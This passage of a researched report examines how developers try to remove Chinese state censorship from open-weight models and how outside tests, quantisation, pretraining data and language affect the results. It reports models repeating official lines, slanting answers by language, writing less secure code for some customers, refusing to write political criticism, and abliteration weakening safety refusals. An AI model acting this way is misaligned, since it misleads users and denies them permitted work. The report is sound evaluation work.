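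By this measure, the share of official-line answers fell from 22% to 0.9%, close to the 0.3% to 0.6% that Nous Research found for five models from Western companies. PyTorchKR's *Arete-27B* (2026) reports that the model was trained on only about 26 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which it went through twice. The example answers came from Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab.

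The answers' factual content improved less than their framing. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score rose from 2.32 for the original Qwen to 2.98 for Arete, while Inkling scored 3.96. Nous Research gave an answer zero if it denied a required fact or replaced it with the state's account. If all of Qwen's official-line answers scored zero, its other answers averaged about 2.97, nearly the same as Arete's overall average. The whole gain could then have come from raising the official-line answers to the level of the others.

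That calculation is rough, because some official-line answers stated the facts while endorsing the government's conduct, and so would have scored above zero. But it suggests that the fine-tuning changed which answers the model would give much more than which facts it had learned. A user who asks Arete about Xinjiang will probably get an answer without propaganda, but it may still omit important facts.

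Nous Research released its weights, training data, questions and grading instructions, so others can repeat or challenge the test. Its design is debatable because the company set out to "reinforce Western values", and its categories include the state versus the free market, on which people who reject the Chinese government's view still disagree. The company removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, but it designed both sets for the same purpose, so the test may make Arete look better than it is. The training and test prompts are all in English, and PyTorchKR points out that no results exist for Chinese or Korean. Since Chinese models often give more official-line answers in Chinese, the 0.9% rate could be well below what a Chinese speaker would see.

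### Side effects on safety and other behaviour

Training a model to stop refusing political questions could also make it more willing to help with dangerous ones. Abliteration, which suppresses the internal signal behind refusals, is particularly risky because a model may use much the same signal to decline a question about Tiananmen and a request for help making explosives. Suppressing it would then weaken both refusals. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect if every training example teaches the model to answer.

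Microsoft's result suggests that developers can avoid this trade-off, since MAI-DS-R1 lost most of R1's political refusals and became better at refusing harmful requests. Microsoft tested the three models on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and found that MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1-1776. The 110,000 safety examples are the likely reason. MAI-DS-R1's lead over R1-1776 does not by itself show that Perplexity made R1 less safe, because R1 was already weak on this benchmark.

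Companies that edit weights more narrowly also report no loss of safety. Multiverse Computing states that its modified Qwen still refuses harmful instructions and resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) describes Hirundo's tests of 17 "decision models" built on Qwen, small models that other companies use to decide which requests an AI system should allow. Hirundo compared how they rated 496 pairs of similar requests, one about China and the other about somewhere else. Its patch reduced the difference in ratings by 46% to 82%, and the models still blocked harmful requests.

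One of the 17 models, from Perplexity, rated requests about China 16 points out of 100 more deserving of restriction than their counterparts before the patch. A cut of 46% to 82% would leave a gap of roughly 3 to 9 points. Leybovich attributes the original gap to Qwen, not to Perplexity's own data. If that is right, Perplexity deliberately removed censorship from R1 but passed it on when it adapted another Chinese model for a different job.

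Removing censorship may have benefits outside politics. Luria reports that the security company CrowdStrike found R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet, against 19% when it did not. Hirundo tested for a similar effect by asking Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service for different customers. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. After the unlearning, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

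Luria presents this as proof that political training in the weights caused the gap and that removing it solves the problem. Hirundo ran the model itself, so a filter on Alibaba's servers cannot explain the gap. But retraining can change several things at once, so the cause is less certain. Hirundo would have a stronger case if it had retrained a second copy on something unrelated to China and the gap had remained. It also tested only one programming task, which it chose because that task showed the clearest gap among 11 in a small trial. Anoni.net notes that in another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Uren observes that the code was poor for everyone, and that even in the best case attackers could break into more than half the apps.

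## Outside tests of modified models: what remains and what replaces it

Outsiders have tested the modified models less thoroughly than the makers have, often with only a handful of questions, but they found problems that the makers' figures did not show. Some answers still followed the Chinese government's line, mostly in Chinese, and in one case refusals returned because of how Perplexity had stored its model.

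### Official answers from "uncensored" copies

The China Media Project, a research group, tested R1 soon after its release. It tried DeepSeek's app, a version on Hugging Face's servers, and copies that developers had modified and labelled "uncensored". It ran the modified copies on its own computers, using a smaller R1 model because the full one was too big.

For one test, the group chose a subject that Chinese media may cover, but only in approved terms. In May 2008 an earthquake struck Wenchuan, in Sichuan province, and badly built schools collapsed on thousands of children. The group asked both models in Chinese how many schoolchildren died in the "tofu-dreg schoolhouses", a common name for such buildings. R1 gave no number. It praised the government's rescue work and referred the user to official statistics, although its chain of thought mentioned an official estimate of 5,000 deaths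 and the dispute over it. The uncensored copy followed the same template, so both would have passed a test that counted only refusals.

The group also asked how many Taiwanese people identify as Taiwanese, a question that institutions in Taiwan regularly poll. In Chinese, the uncensored copy found no "accurate" statistics and wrote that Taiwan "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times". In English, it gave a figure of 50 to 60% but then cast doubt on it, such as by questioning how the surveys were worded. It gave percentages without such doubts when asked how many people in the UK identify as Scottish. That suggests the doubts were specific to Taiwan, though a place whose status causes more diplomatic trouble than Scotland's would have been a closer comparison.

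*Guided Intelligence*, a later report by Colville, Yang and colleagues from the same group, describes the uncensored copies as abliterated. If so, the results make sense, because abliteration suppresses refusals and R1 had not refused the earthquake question in the first place.

In March 2025 the China Media Project tried the free version of R1-1776, which Perplexity had fine-tuned on new answers. It found more nuance in English on most contentious topics, but little change in Chinese. Asked in Chinese about Taiwan, the model gave the same "since ancient times" line. On Xinjiang, it wrote that China's government had done an excellent job and that foreign forces had made "false accusations".

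One clear example is enough to show that some answers still followed the official line, but not how common they were. The group didn't report how many prompts it used or how often such answers appeared before and after the modification. Another weakness is that some of the slant in the local tests may have come from Alibaba's Qwen, which DeepSeek used as the base for most of its smaller R1 models.

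According to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, a developer known as xlr8harder also found that R1-1776 refused a high number of requests in Chinese a few weeks after its release. The developer had used Anthropic's Claude to translate the requests and could not check the translations. The suggested cause was a "generalization failure", in which training that works in one language doesn't fully carry over to another.

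Microsoft found that R1-1776 answered about 99% of prompts. Its test counted official-line responses as answers, so those are compatible with the finding, but the refusals are harder to reconcile with it. The China Media Project quotes no reply from Perplexity, though a Perplexity engineer's response to another group of researchers may explain some of the refusals.

### How refusals came back

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested R1-1776-70B, a smaller version of Perplexity's model that is based on Meta's Llama. They used the model itself to find topics instead of a fixed list of questions. They wrote the opening of its chain of thought, with a line such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and let it continue. They used each topic it produced to start another round. They then had the model generate six requests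 for help with each topic and counted the topic as refused if it rejected at least half.

At 16 bits per weight, the model refused none of ten groups of topics sensitive in China. When the researchers quantised it to 8 bits, it refused all ten, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model described the protests, while the 8-bit model refused with an empty chain of thought. The difference appeared in English and Chinese.

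The engineer confirmed that Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit model during development but served customers an 8-bit quantised version through its API. Rager and colleagues note that this was temporarily the public version. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025, but only in its own service, and people who download the weights often quantise them to run on cheaper hardware.

*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a forum discussion of the result, offers a likely explanation. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. Suppose the format allows only multiples of 0.01, and fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503. Rounding puts it back at 0.50. If most of the changes that removed the refusals were this small, rounding would erase them but keep the larger patterns from DeepSeek's training. Nobody in the discussion had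 measured the changes, so this remains a guess. One participant cited research in which quantisation undid some kinds of unlearning. Unlearning is the general approach Hirundo used on Qwen, so Hirundo's models also need testing at lower precision.

It is unclear how much censorship Perplexity had to remove from the 70B model. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own 70B version refused the sensitive topics, but *R1dacted* found almost no censorship in the models distilled from R1. The studies used different questions and definitions.

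The China Media Project tested R1-1776 before the fix, so it may have used a quantised copy. Quantisation would not fully explain its results, because the 8-bit model refused in both languages, whereas the China Media Project got nuanced answers in English and long answers in Chinese that followed the official line. Quantisation better explains the refusals xlr8harder got, if those requests went through Perplexity's interface.

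### Models built on Chinese models

Developers built most models derived from Chinese ones without trying to remove censorship. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) reports more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen alone. These models include a Brazilian legal research tool and a chatbot for Ugandan languages, whose developers had little reason to check answers about China.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them Chinese and others foreign companies that had adapted Chinese models. They found official Chinese framing in models from all ten. The researchers asked each question three times and judged the answers qualitatively. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, funded the report. The table combines these results with those from the group's earlier tests.

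| Model | Starting point | What the maker wanted | Where official-line answers appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1776 | R1 | To remove Chinese censorship | Taiwan and Xinjiang, in Chinese |
| "Uncensored" copies | A smaller R1 model | To remove refusals | Wenchuan in Chinese, Taiwanese identity in Chinese and English |
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B (US) | Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | A smaller reasoning model | Taiwan, in Chinese and English |
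| Abeja (Japan) | Qwen2.5 | Small, accurate models for Japanese | Xinjiang, religious freedom and China's reputation, in Japanese |
| NurAI (Malaysia) | DeepSeek-V3 | A chatbot aligned with Islamic law | Xinjiang, and Taiwan after a typing error |
| Nvidia's hosted R1 (US) | R1 | To offer R1 to businesses | Taiwan and Xinjiang |

Only the tests of R1-1776 and the uncensored copies show whether an attempt to remove censorship worked. Nvidia appears not to have retrained R1, and leaves any changes to the developers who use it. The China Media Project treats Bespoke-Stratos as an attempt to rehabilitate R1, but describes no training aimed at its political answers. Bespoke-Stratos advised users to keep an open mind about Taiwan, then told them that the island is an integral part of China.

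Abeja's model listed the allegations about Xinjiang alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it identified itself as Alibaba's model and wrote that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". Asked about the Senkaku islands, which both Japan and China claim, it wrote that Japan occupies them if the question used only that Japanese name. When the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it wrote that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times.

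NurAI gave balanced information in English when asked about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When the question contained a stray apostrophe ("it's own country"), it returned the official Chinese line. Colville and colleagues think such errors make a model revert to its original training, and report that other retrained models did the same. That is plausible if the new training data contained mostly error-free sentences, but model output also varies by chance, and three attempts per question are too few to rule out chance as the explanation. A much better test would use dozens of questions, each asked with and without a mistake.

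Some derivatives may not inherit the slant. Willison (2024) summarises earlier tests, also informal, in which a developer found little or no Chinese censorship left in Dolphin, a set of fine-tuned models based on Qwen 2.

### A broader measurement from Vals AI

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, published a much larger comparison on 12 October 2026. According to Ozerov, the company asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of free-response questions about China, including factual questions, requests for opinions, and questions about what governments should do. It asked them in English, Russian, Spanish, and Chinese, using both the simplified script of the mainland and the traditional script used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

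Each model received a "pro-China lean" score from −1 to +1. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or favoured government authority as a principle. Mixed answers scored zero. A model can therefore score as pro-China by defending strong government in general, even if it doesn't repeat official talking points.

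Readers can count refusals as zero, count them as +1, or leave them out, and the choice can change a model's score considerably. A model that refuses half the questions and averages 0.2 on the rest scores 0.1 if refusals count as zero, 0.6 if they count as +1, and 0.2 if they are left out.

The main chart, which appears to run from the most pro-China model to the least, starts with R1 and ends with xAI's Grok 4.7. Chinese and foreign models are mixed in between. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 comes before several Chinese models, and MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, comes after Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

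Most models gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger for Chinese models. Ozerov suspected that models use the language to infer what kind of answer suits the user. Vals AI therefore added a system prompt stating which country the model was deployed in. Telling Chinese models that they were deployed in the United States generally reduced their pro-China lean. A company could use such a prompt without retraining the model, but the weights would remain unchanged.

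The main problem in recent Chinese models was that they repeated the official line. DeepSeek's latest model refused many political questions, but the others rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. In one example from the China Media Project, Alibaba's Qwen3 listed only achievements when asked about China's international reputation, although a 2025 Pew survey found broadly negative views of China around the world.

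Vals AI also tested fine-tuned versions of Qwen. Some had a lower lean and endorsed official positions less often, but the original lean "can still creep out". This supports the makers' claims that retraining helps, and it is consistent with Nous Research's figure of 0.9%, which still allows for an occasional answer that follows the official line.

Scores also sometimes changed substantially when Vals AI required yes-or-no answers, and the models then reasoned more often about what response the tester expected. Running Chinese models as coding agents typically reduced both refusals and official-line answers. But in some routine tasks, models inserted wording that implied Taiwan belongs to China, and OpenAI's latest image model did too. So a modified model that does well on political questions still needs testing on ordinary work.

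### Slant from pretraining data

American models also show some lean towards Beijing, which suggests a cause beyond Chinese developers' post-training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of one possible cause, state media in the training data.

CulturaX is a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the matches.

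To test the effect, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an American model with little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on different kinds of Chinese text. They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English. The version trained on 6,400 scripted news articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text also raised favourability, but by less. The effect was strongest in Chinese and also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese.

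The slant survived post-training in English, but that training had no political aim, so the result doesn't show that targeted fine-tuning would fail to remove censorship. It could explain why R1-1776 answers differently in English and Chinese. Perplexity may have changed how the model responds to familiar sensitive questions without changing most of what it learned from Chinese text. This explanation is unproven because nobody outside DeepSeek knows what was in R1's pretraining data.

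The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers across languages. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the split was about even. In a study of 37 other countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more favourably models tended to answer questions about its government in that country's own language.

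Chinese text could be more patriotic for reasons other than state control, but differences between simplified and traditional Chinese are some evidence that those reasons aren't the whole explanation. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) includes an example of ChatGPT describing the Uyghurs differently in the two scripts. Vals AI also found slightly more pro-China answers in simplified Chinese.

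*Model Audit*, a page on the researchers' project website, repeats the language comparison on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Every model gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only because its English answers were also strongly pro-China. Pretraining on web text may therefore explain a slant that many models share, but DeepSeek's additional slant must have another cause, most likely its developer's choices of data or post-training.

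### Has one bias replaced another?

In a Hugging Face comment titled *Sad to see global research being torn apart because of political stance*, Charleyxiao accused Perplexity of imposing a "Western-centric narrative" with R1-1776, which is named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. A blog post, *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), argued that Perplexity had swapped one form of censorship for another, and also criticised DeepSeek.

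Neither post tested the model, and a name is poor evidence of how a model answers. But the criticism does identify a gap in Perplexity's own evidence. The company promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", but training on topics that China censors, with answers from an undisclosed source, could correct the Chinese government's omissions while introducing someone else's. A tester could check by asking R1 and R1-1776 the same questions about American foreign policy or the war in Gaza, and seeing whether R1-1776 omits facts or criticism that R1 includes. The objection is partly true of Nous Research's Arete, which the company built to promote Western values.

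Models adapted for other countries provide more direct evidence of new restrictions. The China Media Project found that a version of R1 from Ola, an Indian technology company, answered questions about China that DeepSeek's version refused. But it refused anything critical of the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, replying that the subject was beyond its abilities. This looks like censorship for a new government, but the group did not report how unmodified R1 answered the same questions about Modi, so it is not certain that Ola added the refusals.

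Colville and colleagues found something similar in a model a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. In English, it described human rights abuses in prisons the UAE ran in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and emphasised the government's denial. The university may have trained it to do so, but the *Nature* results suggest that Arabic text from countries with little press freedom could have had a similar effect.

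### What would count as neutral?

Several tests, including CAISI's, use American models as the standard, so they show whether a modified Chinese model has become more like American ones. But the American models are also biased, especially in Chinese, and some avoid criticizing authoritarian governments even in English.

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked models for politically critical flyers and poems. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so the standard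 would depend on which American model was chosen.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* summarises the *PNAS Nexus* study from which Interpretic took its questions. Every model in the study refused more often in Chinese than in English, but refusal rates differed more between Chinese and foreign models than between the two languages.

Testers can also ask the same model matching questions about different countries, as the China Media Project did with Taiwan and Scotland. This reveals special treatment without relying on another company's model. It works less well when the facts differ, because a fair answer about two governments' human rights records need not be equally critical of both. Comparing a model's answers in two languages can also miss bias, since DeepSeek V4 Pro is fairly consistent and strongly pro-China in both.

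A usable standard has to depend on the question. On the Wenchuan schools, a good answer would give the official death toll and explain why people dispute it. On whether Taiwan should be independent, a good answer would set out the main positions and attribute each to the people who hold it, and the model would need to treat a comparable dispute elsewhere the same way. Testers would have to write these requirements before seeing any answers, and test the model in Chinese as well as English.
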